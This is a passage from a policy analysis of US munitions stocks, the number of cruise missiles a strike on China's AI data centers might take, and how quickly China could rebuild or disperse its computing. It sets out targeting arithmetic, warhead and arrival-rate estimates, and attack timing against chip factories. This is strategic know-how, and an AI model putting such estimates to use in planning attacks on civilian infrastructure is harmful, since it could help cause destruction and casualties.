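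Labor is also scarce. According to Ruhe and Cicurel, 56 percent of aerospace and defense companies report trouble hiring skilled manufacturing workers, and nearly 15 percent of the defense industry's employees left in 2024, more than double the rate in other manufacturing. A new machinist or ordnance technician can take years to train. To add a second shift, a factory needs these workers before it needs new buildings.

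In a campaign against China, unlike in the Iran war, the United States would be attacking one of its own suppliers. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of the small motors that steer a missile's fins. It restricted exports in April 2025 and again that October. CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* describes American and allied efforts to rebuild their own supply as early-stage, and Doshi and colleagues doubt that current investments in critical materials will yield enough for a war in 2027 or 2028. After an American strike on its data centers, China would presumably stop exports altogether. But each missile needs only a small amount of these metals, so a stockpile bought in advance could keep production lines running for some time. Doshi and colleagues want the government to buy such a reserve of scarce inputs now.

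### A build-up without a plan

The Pentagon is also poorly organised to decide which shortage to fix first. The GAO audit of 19 November found that it has no overall plan for munitions and no office responsible for directing the recovery and checking its progress. Officials from the military services told the auditors that without such an office it may be hard to reduce shortages at any level. The Pentagon created a Munitions Acceleration Council in July 2025 to speed up missile production, but the council still had no signed charter by November 2026, according to *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild* (John, 2026).

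Pentagon officials admitted to GAO auditors that, without a plan, the department can end up reacting to world events. For example, the audit found that the Army expanded artillery shell production in response to shortages that aid to allies had worsened. The Army did not base the expansion on the Pentagon's calculation of how many shells it needed. GAO warns that reacting this way could leave the military with too many of some munitions while others stay short. Congress appropriated at least $25 billion for munitions in 2025 alone.

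The auditors also found that the Pentagon has not regularly checked its central munitions database against the services' records. Senior officials may therefore know less precisely how many missiles remain than the secrecy around the figures suggests. That would matter in a long campaign, when they would have to decide each month how many missiles they could spare.

Fixing the management problems GAO criticizes could help when two missiles need the same scarce part, although it would not make rocket motors cure faster. At present, no single office decides whether the next batch of propellant should go to Patriots or Tomahawks.

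### Could the new contracts bring the dates forward?

Some changes support a more optimistic view. Hurst told Breaking Defense that companies will face penalties if they miss their agreed production increases (*Pentagon's Munitions Acceleration Council identifies 14 critical weapons for 2027*, 2026). Publicly traded companies with framework agreements increased their capital spending by 31 percent in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, although the figures for RTX, Boeing and Honeywell include their civilian businesses. Raytheon doesn't need a new factory to triple its Tomahawk output, because it already has capacity for about 600 a year.

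The August contract could save time on negotiation. If Congress provides the 2027 money in January and the Navy immediately orders its 785 Tomahawks under that contract, the first would arrive in November 2029, assuming the same 34-month production lead time. That is four months ahead of CSIS's forecast. If Raytheon and its suppliers had started on the order the day Raytheon signed the contract, before Congress voted the money, the first would arrive in June 2029.

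To do better than that, Raytheon would have to build the missiles faster. CSIS estimates that advanced missiles and interceptors take 25 to 51 months to manufacture, and thinks that multiyear agreements and direct deals with suppliers could shorten this. If Tomahawk production took only 25 months and the work had begun in August, the first missiles would come in September 2028. That is about the best the contract could achieve, and it would require every supplier to stay on schedule while the same companies expand production of a dozen other weapons. More than three months after the contract, *Fortune* was still reporting late 2030 as CSIS's date.

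The Pentagon can also get missiles sooner by taking ones that allies have ordered. Its earlier schedules showed no deliveries of THAAD ballistic missile interceptors to American forces between August 2023 and April 2027. The latest schedules show deliveries throughout 2026, apparently because the Pentagon moved foreign customers back in the queue. It may be doing the same with Japan's Tomahawks. This increases American stocks within months but not the world's supply of missiles, and the allies who wait longer include some that the United States would want on its side against China.

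Munitions production since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 is another reason for caution. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis Era Munitions*, published by the National Defense University, compares four munitions whose production rose by very different amounts after the invasion. The United States quickly funded factories and signed contracts, but this did not explain the differences. Output rose most for the munitions that the military had put on contract before the crisis. The sample is small, and today's orders are much larger than those of 2022. Still, the pattern fits the two missiles here, since JASSM entered the Iran war with a full order book and Tomahawk with a nearly empty one.

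The orders placed in 2026 and 2027 will likewise add to supply in the next decade. CSIS expects the new facilities to come into use over five to seven years. If Raytheon then has orders to match its capacity, it could replace all the Tomahawks fired at Iran in about a year. A president could count on that rate of resupply for strikes on AI sites in 2032, but for strikes in 2027 would have to manage with what the Navy bought when it was buying 86 a year.

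## How many missiles would an initial strike take?

An initial strike on China's AI sites could take anywhere from about 90 missiles to more than 7,000, depending on assumptions that public sources cannot settle. The arithmetic itself is short:

missiles needed = (sites × buildings per site × warheads per building) ÷ share of missiles that arrive and work

A warhead here means one missile that reaches its building and explodes. Some missiles break down, miss or are shot down, so the number to launch is the number of warheads needed divided by the share of missiles that arrive and work. If that share is 70 percent, an attacker who wants 70 explosions has to launch 100 missiles.

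### Three cases

Every input in this table is an assumption. The three cases are meant to cover a wide range, and none reflects a known military plan.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sites (assumed) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Buildings per site (assumed) | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Warheads per building (assumed) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Share that arrive and work (assumed) | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Missiles per site | about 4 | about 29 | 120 |
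| Missiles for the whole strike | about 90 | about 1,140 | 7,200 |

The middle case has 40 sites with 10 buildings each, or 400 buildings. Two warheads per building makes 800, and dividing by 0.7 gives about 1,140 missiles. That is slightly more than the number of Tomahawks the United States reportedly fired in the Iran campaign, and nearly a third of the 3,600 or so long-range missiles it probably had left afterwards. The low case would hardly affect that stock, while the high case would need twice as many missiles as exist.

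The number of missiles per site also affects how long an attacker can go on striking new sites after the first night. It is the *m* in the formula for that duration, and it is about 27 times larger in the high case than in the low one.

The high total is 81 times the low total. Warheads per building account for a factor of 4 in that spread, buildings per site for 3.75, the number of sites for 3, and the share of missiles that arrive for 1.8. The next table changes one input at a time from the middle case.

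| Input changed | Total at its low-case value | Total at its high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads per building (1 or 4) | 570 | 2,290 |
| Buildings per site (4 or 15) | 460 | 1,710 |
| Sites (20 or 60) | 570 | 1,710 |
| Share that arrive and work (90% or 50%) | 890 | 1,600 |

The total varies most with the number of warheads per building, and almost as much with the number of buildings per site. No single input brings it close to 7,200, which it reaches only when all four are unfavorable to the attacker at once.

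### How many sites?

The best public count of AI data centers comes from the research group Epoch AI, which lists 96. It treats neighboring buildings with the same operator or hardware owner as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 kilometers apart, which is close to the meaning of "AI site" here. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the 96 held 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. In September, the list had 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

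Fewer than a hundred places may hold almost half of the world's AI compute. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list have about a quarter of the list's electrical capacity for computing equipment. But Epoch AI warns that the list misses many data centers of less than 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. An attacker might need to hit only a few large sites to destroy half of a country's compute, but destroying 90 percent would mean hitting many smaller ones too.

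Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and public data on China are very thin. Only three of the 86 sites in the September list were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of Epoch AI's data. Globaia attributes this to what researchers can verify from open sources and does not treat it as a sign of how much China has built. Epoch AI depends heavily on building permits and company statements as well as satellite images, and countries vary greatly in how they publish permits. An older dataset, described in *GPU Clusters* by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025. It lists Chinese systems anonymously and rounds their specifications.

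A rough estimate for China is still possible. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts China's share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 15 percent, against about 75 percent for the United States. If Chinese sites were as large on average as the 96 on Epoch AI's list, 15 percent of the world's compute would fill about 31 of them. Uncertainty in Epoch AI's coverage alone widens that to between 18 and 48. Export controls limit the chips China can buy, so its sites probably hold less compute each, which would raise the number.

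China's trade promotion council reports that, according to an official survey, the country had 42 large "intelligent computing clusters", each with roughly 10,000 AI chips or more, at the end of 2025 (CCPIT, 2026). This is close to the 40 sites in the middle case, but the match may be a coincidence. Two clusters can share one site, China has kept building since, and the count does not measure how much of the country's AI compute is outside these clusters.

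In published modelling of how far the United States and China could delay each other's AI by destroying compute, the number of targets is also several dozen. That count includes chip factories as well as data centers, so it is only a loose check. Overall, the evidence makes 20 to 60 sites a reasonable range for China, with no good reason to prefer any number within it.

Some of the compute that Chinese companies use may be outside China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that people can use many AI supercomputers remotely, for example through cloud services, so a machine's location doesn't show who is using it. A strike confined to Chinese territory would not hit any capacity these companies rent abroad.

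### How many buildings?

Public data on buildings are even scarcer than data on sites. Epoch AI estimates total power of about 147 megawatts per building at one very large American site, which implies seven or eight buildings for the capacity now running there. Most sites are much smaller. The 96 sites on the list average about 200 megawatts, including cooling, which is enough for one or two buildings of that size. Ten buildings at each of 40 Chinese sites therefore seems like a lot, unless the buildings are small.

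Total electricity use gives another way to test the three cases. Epoch AI's sites have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. If they represent 46 percent of the world's AI capacity, the world has about 43 gigawatts, and a 15 percent share for China would be a little over 6. Divided among the buildings assumed in each case, that gives:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total buildings | 80 | 400 | 900 |
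| Average power per building | 80 MW | 16 MW | 7 MW |

These averages are crude because they come from dividing power between countries in proportion to compute. Chinese chips generally need more electricity for the same work, so China's total is probably above 6 gigawatts. Even so, the low case resembles a country that has put its AI chips in large new buildings, and the middle case resembles one that has mostly used buildings the size of a traditional 20-megawatt data center. The high case is implausible as a count of buildings full of AI chips, because even doubling China's power would leave only 14 megawatts per building.

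The total could reach 900 if an attacker could not tell which buildings at a site held AI chips and decided to hit all of them, including offices, ordinary cloud servers and half-empty halls. The American government presumably knows much more than Epoch AI does about Chinese data centers, but it has published no count.

If a country spreads a fixed number of chips over more sites, each site will usually need fewer buildings. The high case raises both the number of sites and the number of buildings per site, which is another reason to treat 7,200 as an outer limit.

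### How many warheads per building?

Two American strikes on Syria can be used to check this input, because officials published the number of missiles used against each site. Neither strike supports the low case's assumption of one warhead per building.

On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France attacked three sites connected with Syria's chemical weapons. They aimed the most missiles at the Barzah research center in Damascus. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Press Briefing by Pentagon Chief Spokesperson Dana W. White* (2018) confirms the widely reported figure of 76 missiles fired at Barzah, 57 Tomahawks and 19 JASSMs. Lieutenant General Kenneth McKenzie told reporters that the center's three buildings and parking deck no longer existed.

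That comes to 19 missiles per structure, almost five times the four warheads in the high case. At 76 missiles per site, striking 40 sites would take 3,040 missiles even if every one reached its target.

The Barzah strike probably used more missiles than an AI site would need. The planners expected to face some of the most heavily defended airspace in the world, so they may have fired extra missiles to allow for losses. McKenzie said that all the missiles reached their targets. Even if Syria shot down more than a dozen, as it claimed, some 60 would have landed on four structures. The Pentagon also believed that the center probably contained chemical and nerve agents, and it designed the attack to limit their release, which would be unnecessary at a data center. The strike was also meant as a political message, and McKenzie called it "overwhelming". An attacker who wanted only to stop AI training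 for some months could settle for less than complete demolition.

In other ways, the Barzah strike may understate how many missiles are needed. A new AI data center building can cover far more ground than a laboratory, and a single 1,000-pound-class warhead might wreck only part of it. Syria's defenses were also much weaker than China's, but the formula accounts for that in the share of missiles that arrive.

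The allies also used 22 missiles on a storage facility and 7 on a bunker that night, so the number can vary a lot by target. In total they used 105 missiles against three targets. The average of 35 is near the middle case's 29 per site, but all three targets were much smaller than a large data center campus.

In the earlier strike, on 7 April 2017, two destroyers aimed 59 Tomahawks at Shayrat airfield, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement from Pentagon Spokesman Capt. Jeff Davis on U.S. strike in Syria* (2017). The missiles targeted aircraft, hardened shelters, fuel stores, ammunition bunkers, air defenses and radars. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, said jets were flying from Shayrat again the same day (Winsor, Jacobo and colleagues, *Syrian jets take off from air base hit by US*, 2017).

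The United States was not trying to close Shayrat when it fired 59 missiles at the base. A military spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that American forces had deliberately left the airstrip alone, and defense officials repeated to BuzzFeed News (*The Syrian Airfield The US Hit Is Back In Business*) that they had never meant to make the airfield unusable. The count of 59 therefore understates what it takes to shut a place down. It may also overstate the number needed for an AI site, because an airfield has dozens of separate targets spread over a wide area, some of them built to survive bombing.

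An attacker may not know for some time whether it has fired enough missiles. The official accounts of damage at Shayrat, for example, call for some caution. Three days after the strike, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis on the U.S. Military Response* (2017) put the loss at 20 percent of Syria's working aircraft and said that Syria could no longer refuel or rearm planes at the base. Yet the two jets that took off on the day of the strike had reportedly attacked targets held by Islamic State. At the Barzah briefing a year later, a reporter recalled that the Pentagon had thought Shayrat was operating again within a couple of months. McKenzie's assessment of Barzah was also an initial one, given within hours of the attack.

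A more recent strike is closer to the middle case. In June 2025 an American submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawks at Iran's Isfahan nuclear complex, and satellite images showed damage to many buildings, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2025). Israel had already bombed Isfahan, so the Tomahawks did only part of the damage.

Two to four warheads seems a fair assumption for an ordinary industrial building. The strike on Barzah shows that commanders may use many more in practice because they worry about failing in public.

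### How many would arrive?

The Syrian strikes suggest that nearly all American cruise missiles arrive when defenses are weak. McKenzie reported no failures among the Tomahawks in 2018, and reporters questioning him said "a couple" had failed in 2017. The low case's assumption that 90 percent arrive would therefore be cautious for Syria, but it would be optimistic against China's stronger defenses. The 70 and 50 percent figures are guesses, because no American cruise missile has flown against those defenses.

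The formula also produces an average, so results would vary between buildings. In the middle case, an attacker has about 2.9 missiles for each building and needs two of them to work. If it rounds up to three, each with an independent 70 percent chance of working, the probability that at least two work is 78 percent, so about 86 of the 400 buildings would receive fewer warheads than planned. Sending four missiles per building raises the probability to 92 percent but increases the total from 1,140 to 1,600.

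The same kind of safety margin takes many more missiles under the high case's assumptions. If only half of the missiles work, the attacker must send 12 at each building to have at least a 90 percent chance of landing four warheads on it, or 10,800 missiles for 900 buildings. In practice, losses would probably cluster, because missiles flying to the same place on the same night face the same defenders. Some sites might escape almost untouched while others took more hits than necessary. The attacker could hold some missiles back until it knew what had survived, but that would give the defender time to react, and the extra missiles would become part of a follow-up wave.

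The checks on buildings and warheads narrow the range somewhat. If China's AI compute is in 80 to 400 buildings, each building takes two to four warheads, and 70 percent of missiles arrive and work, an initial strike needs about 230 to 2,290 missiles. That is between about 6 percent and nearly two thirds of the long-range stock the United States probably had left after the Iran war. The estimate excludes missiles fired at anything else, including China's air defenses.

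## How quickly could the struck side rebuild or disperse its computing?

A single strike that destroyed 90 percent of China's AI compute would probably delay the country's build-out by between five months and a little over a year, provided that new chips kept arriving. To delay it by several years, the attacker would also have to cut off the supply of chips or destroy most of the new ones as China installed them. A wrecked data center takes a long time to repair, but its owner can recover sooner if another building has room for the chips.

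### Repairing a bombed data center

The best public evidence on repair times comes from Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain in March 2026. In Bahrain, a drone that landed nearby damaged the building. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments.

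AWS kept lengthening its estimate of the repair time. It first estimated several hours, but soon changed that to at least a day (404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*). By 3 March it expected a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). On 30 April the estimate was several months (Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*), and AWS's status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026).

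Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers meant to keep running if a neighboring zone fails. That arrangement failed in the Gulf because the attacks damaged several sites at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). The drones hit two of the three UAE zones. The Bahrain region lost a second zone some weeks after the first and went completely offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) dates the second failure to April, but *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), an incident log kept by the AWS customer Alkira, puts it at about 23 March.

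In mid-September AWS gave up on restoring the Bahrain region's resources and those of one UAE zone. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged infrastructure (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS gave no completion date for the UAE and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

A few drones therefore put some of these sites out of service for more than six months. Iran's attack drones usually carry much smaller warheads than a Tomahawk, which suggests that a data center can stay shut for a long time without being destroyed. But Amazon also had reasons to be slow. The region was still under threat, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site months after the drones did. Most customers were already working elsewhere, so Amazon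 lost little by waiting. A government that had just lost most of its AI compute would be in much more of a hurry.

### A model of the delay

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how far the United States and China could set each other back by destroying compute. It covers whole countries, so it counts new data centers as well as repaired ones.

The estimate starts with the AI system the attacker wants to prevent, such as a superintelligence, and the effective compute needed to train it. Effective compute depends on both the number of chips and the efficiency of the software. If engineers learn to train the same system with half as many calculations, they double their effective compute without buying any chips.

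The model then forecasts how much compute each country will have. It takes worldwide growth from a forecast by Romeo Dean, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how compute is distributed. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total, close to the 15 percent in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The model lowers this to 9 percent by the date of the strike because it assumes the US government will by then have partly cut off China's legal and smuggled chip imports and its use of rented computers abroad.

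The model borrows its treatment of software progress from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Researchers need chips to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do some of the research themselves, so losing chips also slows the improvement of algorithms. Finally, the model removes the destroyed chips from the forecast and compares when the defender reaches the target with and without the attack.

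A one-time strike on data centers has very little effect in this model, even if it destroys 90 percent of existing compute, because the defender's growing purchases soon outweigh the loss.

Attacking chip factories produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long. At most about ten factories in the world make or package the most advanced AI chips, and the model's author thinks losing them would probably remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years. These attacks work best early, before most of the chips the defender will need have been made. By the time AI systems are obviously powerful, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs, so a government would have to attack the factories before it had much evidence that the danger was real.

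Striking factories and data centers together barely raises the peak delay, but it keeps the attack effective for longer because a defender that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones. Delays are longest in the scenario where the attacker keeps striking, destroying 90 percent of existing compute at the start and then 90 percent of whatever the defender adds each month. With the factories also destroyed, the defender gets few new chips and soon loses most of those.

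The author puts the delay at roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario, because by then software is improving so fast that the defender needs fewer and fewer chips.

### Giving one developer all the surviving chips

The defender can also make up for lost compute by diverting chips from other uses. In the model, the government gives the leading developer 90 percent of all compute that survives or is built afterwards, and the developer uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and chip factories. If the attacker hits only the factories, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

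Suppose a country's leading developer has 20 percent of the national compute, and a strike destroys 90 percent of the total. The government then gives the developer nine tenths of what remains, or 9 percent of the pre-strike total. The developer's compute has fallen by 55 percent, compared with 90 percent for the country as a whole. The compute available for research falls by less, because the developer also stops serving customers, who in the model had been using 37 percent of its compute. In this example, a strike that destroyed less than 78 percent of the country's compute would leave the developer with more than it had before.

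In the model, this transfer happens in the same month as the strike, which seems too fast. The surviving chips would be spread across many places and owners. Chinese companies also use both Nvidia and domestic chips, and engineers have to rework programs written for one before they run well on the other. Still, a government could stop most commercial use in days, and the leading developer would need only part of the surviving compute to recover much of its loss.

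### The delays in numbers

A simpler calculation gives a rough estimate of how long the effects of each kind of attack would last. It measures how late the defender would reach the amount of compute it had planned to have one year after the attack. It assumes that compute grows by a factor of 2.25 each year, which is the rate in Dean's forecast. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* also uses that rate for the world's production.

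| Attack | Delay in chips | Delay in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of existing compute once | 5 months | 3 months |
| Stop 90% of new chips | 2.2 years | 7 months |
| Destroy 90% of existing compute and stop 90% of new chips | 2.8 years | 1.2 years |
| The same, and destroy 90% of the new chips that still arrive | 5.6 years | 2.2 years |

The middle column counts only chips, while the right-hand column also includes software improvements at the rate given by RAND, an American research organization. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continues after an attack, better software makes up for many of the missing chips.

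Those shorter delays assume that software progress doesn't slow down when researchers lose their chips. In the delay model, progress does slow down, so the real delays would probably be longer than the right-hand column suggests. But AI systems are also taking over more of the research, and could make software improve faster than it did up to 2023. That would help a defender with enough surviving chips to run these systems, but could hurt one that had lost nearly all its chips, since its automated researchers would stop too.

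The result in the third row is the same whether the attacker stops the new chips at the factory or destroys them after installation. Destroying installed chips could take far more missiles, because the attacker would have to strike new sites every month but might need to strike a factory only once. The 5.6-year delay in the last row is an upper limit, because the attacker would have to keep chip supply down for more than six years to cause it, and the defender would surely rebuild some factories in that time.

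Slower growth makes every delay longer. If China's compute grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, it would lose 14 months' worth of chips in the single strike in the first row, rather than five. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, slightly faster than the factor of 2.25 a year assumed here. But most of those machines are American, and a country under export controls may not keep up.

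### Would China still get chips and buildings?

All these delays are based on China continuing to receive chips. A war with the United States would immediately stop part of that supply. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, but those sales need American licenses. Smuggling would also become harder, though probably not impossible.

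China would then have to rely on its own production. Press reports in September 2025 said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. This figure is only a rough guide to how much compute China could add in wartime, because it was a target and an Ascend chip is less powerful than Nvidia's best.

If imports made up half of China's new compute and an embargo ended them on the day of the strike, a single strike would delay China by about 13 months instead of five. The United States could gain the extra delay without firing another missile. It could also impose the embargo years earlier, which would slow the growth of China's compute and leave it with less to lose in a strike.

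The model's factory scenario fits an American attack on China less well. Many of the most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, which the United States might be defending and would be very unlikely to bomb. It would have to rely on export controls to keep those chips from China. It could use missiles only against factories on Chinese territory, and these would add to the number of targets. War could also disrupt chip production unintentionally. Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI* examines how a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz might affect AI chips and data centers. Fighting near Taiwan would threaten the industry far more directly.

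New chips also need a building with enough power. A large data center can go up quickly if cost is not a constraint. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built its first big supercomputer, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days in 2024 by using an existing factory building. The electrical equipment can take much longer. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American foreign-policy think tank FPRI, says that even small shortages of copper or of the special steel in transformers can delay a data center by years. That may be less of a problem for China, which refines more copper and makes more transformers than any other country.

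Older data centers could only partly replace the ones that were struck. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, and that older data centers can't run such racks without being rebuilt. In an emergency, the owner might put fewer chips in each rack and accept slower connections between them. That would use more floor space, but it could bring some chips back into service within weeks.

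### Who would pay to rebuild under fire?

Private investors might not fund rebuilding after an attack. The delay model's author acknowledges that attacks would frighten investors and insurers, but assumes that the defending government would provide whatever money was needed to keep the build-out on schedule.

The UAE gives some idea of how rebuilding or dispersal might go. Before the war, it was planning a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American companies. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the country is now revising the project. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity but had still not signed a lease by September, more than a year after the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware. The war may not be the only reason. Amazon, meanwhile, kept to its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly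 on new infrastructure, and unveiled another $6 billion campus in Louisiana in the weeks before its September announcement.

Amazon could keep investing because it had safe places to build. Chinese companies would have nowhere safe inside China, and many foreign governments would hesitate to host them during a war with the United States. So the money would have to come from the Chinese state, which can order banks and state-owned companies to keep funding and building data centers. It would probably do so if its leaders believed the United States was trying to stop them from getting a decisive technology. They might not if the war was going badly and the army needed the same electricity, chips and engineers.

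### What if some strikes fail?

The model assumes that the attacker destroys 90 percent of the compute, no matter how many sites or missiles that takes. In the middle case for an initial strike, with three missiles sent at each building, about 78 percent of the buildings would receive as many warheads as planned. If an attacker targeted buildings holding 90 percent of China's compute and wrecked only 78 percent of them, it would destroy about 70 percent of the country's compute.

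This makes little difference in a single strike, where it shortens the delay from five months to four, but it matters much more in a long campaign. An attacker that kept destroying 90 percent of everything new would set the defender back 2.8 years in chips. At 70 percent the delay would be 1.5 years, and at 50 percent it would be ten months. The last few sites matter most because each halving of the surviving compute adds another ten months.

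Those are probably also the hardest sites to find. An attacker that struck every month would need an up-to-date list of AI sites, including any opened since the previous wave. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on competition between states over AI, compares such a list to the ones Cold War militaries kept of each other's airfields and missile silos. Silos took years to build and stayed where they were, whereas a defender can move racks of chips by truck, though not the power supply they need.

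### Many small sites

The UAE already plans to replace its single ten-square-mile computing campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the government is also considering putting the project underground.

Dispersal can slow training because a large AI system normally needs all its chips to work together. Each group of chips processes different data and calculates how the system should change. The groups then combine their results before starting the next batch. Combining results takes very little time inside one building, but between distant sites it may leave the chips idle for much of the time.

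If a system has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes), one full update at two bytes per parameter is two terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a one-terabit-per-second link. If a round of calculation takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every round, training takes almost twice as long. If they exchange updates only once every 100 rounds, the exchanges add less than 1 percent to the training time.

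In tests so far, less frequent exchanges have made the resulting AI system only slightly worse. Douillard and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind found in *DiLoCo* that eight groups of chips could train a language model equally well while communicating 500 times less than usual. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles and colleagues (2025) found that the method compared better with ordinary training as the models got larger. The company Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train a model on machines on three continents, and kept its chips busy 83 to 96 percent of the time.

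These experiments used models of at most about 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, so the loss might be greater at full scale. But Google has trained its large Gemini models across several data centers since 2023, using its own fast network. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is easier to spread out, because most of the chips only generate attempts and need an updated copy of the model only occasionally. A defender with good fiber-optic links between its sites would therefore probably lose roughly 5 to 20 percent of its speed through dispersal, far less than it would lose if an attack destroyed 90 percent of its compute.

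Money may be a bigger obstacle than time. Every extra site needs its own land, grid connection, cooling and staff, and a company that builds spare capacity has to pay for chips it may not need. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that the United States should invest at least $500 billion more in AI compute by 2030 than it currently plans, and another $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses. The $500 billion would meet ordinary demand as well as provide backup, so only part of it is a cost of protection. Still, the gap between the two sums suggests that guarding data centers costs much less than building enough of them to withstand losing some.

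Underground halls would cost much more than guards and fences, because the builder has to excavate the space and remove the chips' heat. The equipment that carries the heat away usually stands outdoors, so an attack could still interrupt the work in a buried hall, but the owner would be more likely to keep its chips. That might justify the expense for a country that can't easily import replacements, at least for the chips it uses to train its most advanced systems.

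China would also have to decide when to disperse. If it did so in peacetime, it would have to pay for extra sites and accept slower training every year, perhaps for an attack that never came. If it waited, it would have to move the chips that survived the first strike during a war, as countries have done with bombed factories in the past. A government that took the threat seriously might keep its large campuses but prepare smaller sites with power and cooling in advance. These sites would also be hard to count from outside the country.

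## What happened when past air campaigns had to hit the same targets again?

Within about six months of the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran was again making ballistic missiles in large numbers. Israel and the United States bombed many of the same missile plants again in the spring of 2026, but Iran had barely repaired its main nuclear sites. After American raids on its ball-bearing factories in 1943, Germany recovered during a four-month pause in the attacks. In NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo, a small stock of cruise missiles ran down quickly.

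### Iran's missile plants

Israel first tried to cripple Iran's missile production in October 2024, when it destroyed planetary mixers, the large machines that blend solid rocket fuel. It attacked the mixing buildings again during the twelve-day war of June 2025. In *Always Be Casting*, Parkin counted the concrete pits in which Iran casts rocket motors to estimate how many it could make. He concluded that Israel concentrated on mixing and left most other steps in making the fuel alone. Shahroud, the newest and largest plant, was largely untouched in the June war. Output could return quickly if mixers were not the bottleneck, or if Iran could replace them.

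Iran's missile output returned quickly. Gambrell (2025), in *Fearing Another War with Israel, Iran Begins Rebuilding Missile Sites*, found construction at Parchin and Shahroud three months after the war but no sign of new mixers, which Chinese firms sell. By December, an Israeli officer had told lawmakers that factories were working around the clock, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Accelerates Ballistic Missile Production, Israel Warns* (2025). The factories had gone back to older methods that did not need the mixers.

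*Interim Assessment* (2026), by the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, estimates that Iran had about 3,000 ballistic missiles before the June 2025 war, 1,500 after it and 2,500 by February 2026. That is a gain of 1,000 in eight months, or about 125 a month if all of them were new.

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026. Within a month it had damaged four propellant plants, including Shahroud and Parchin, and at least 29 launch sites, according to a *Washington Post* analysis summarized by Iran Watch (2026). Alma Center counted more than 4,700 strikes on the missile program in the first three weeks. That is more than the roughly 3,600 long-range missiles the United States probably had left after the war. So many strikes were possible only because aircraft could soon drop ordinary bombs from close range.

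This time the attackers also hit much more of the supply chain. In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, Lamson (2026) counts more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites struck between 2024 and 2026, almost 20 for cruise missiles and more than 20 for drones. The sites included plants for guidance, engines, warheads and launchers.

The broader campaign seems to have worked better, though not as well as officials claimed. In April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iran could no longer build missiles at all. Croucher (2026), in *How Iran can still build missiles*, cites a Western official who in November estimated output at up to 50 missiles a month, about half the prewar rate. The biggest plants were still not operating, and Iran was using parts it had stockpiled before the war and parts it could still buy abroad. Lamson likewise thinks that any production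 since April has mostly been assembly from finished parts, and that it will end when the parts run out unless Iran rebuilds the factories that made them.

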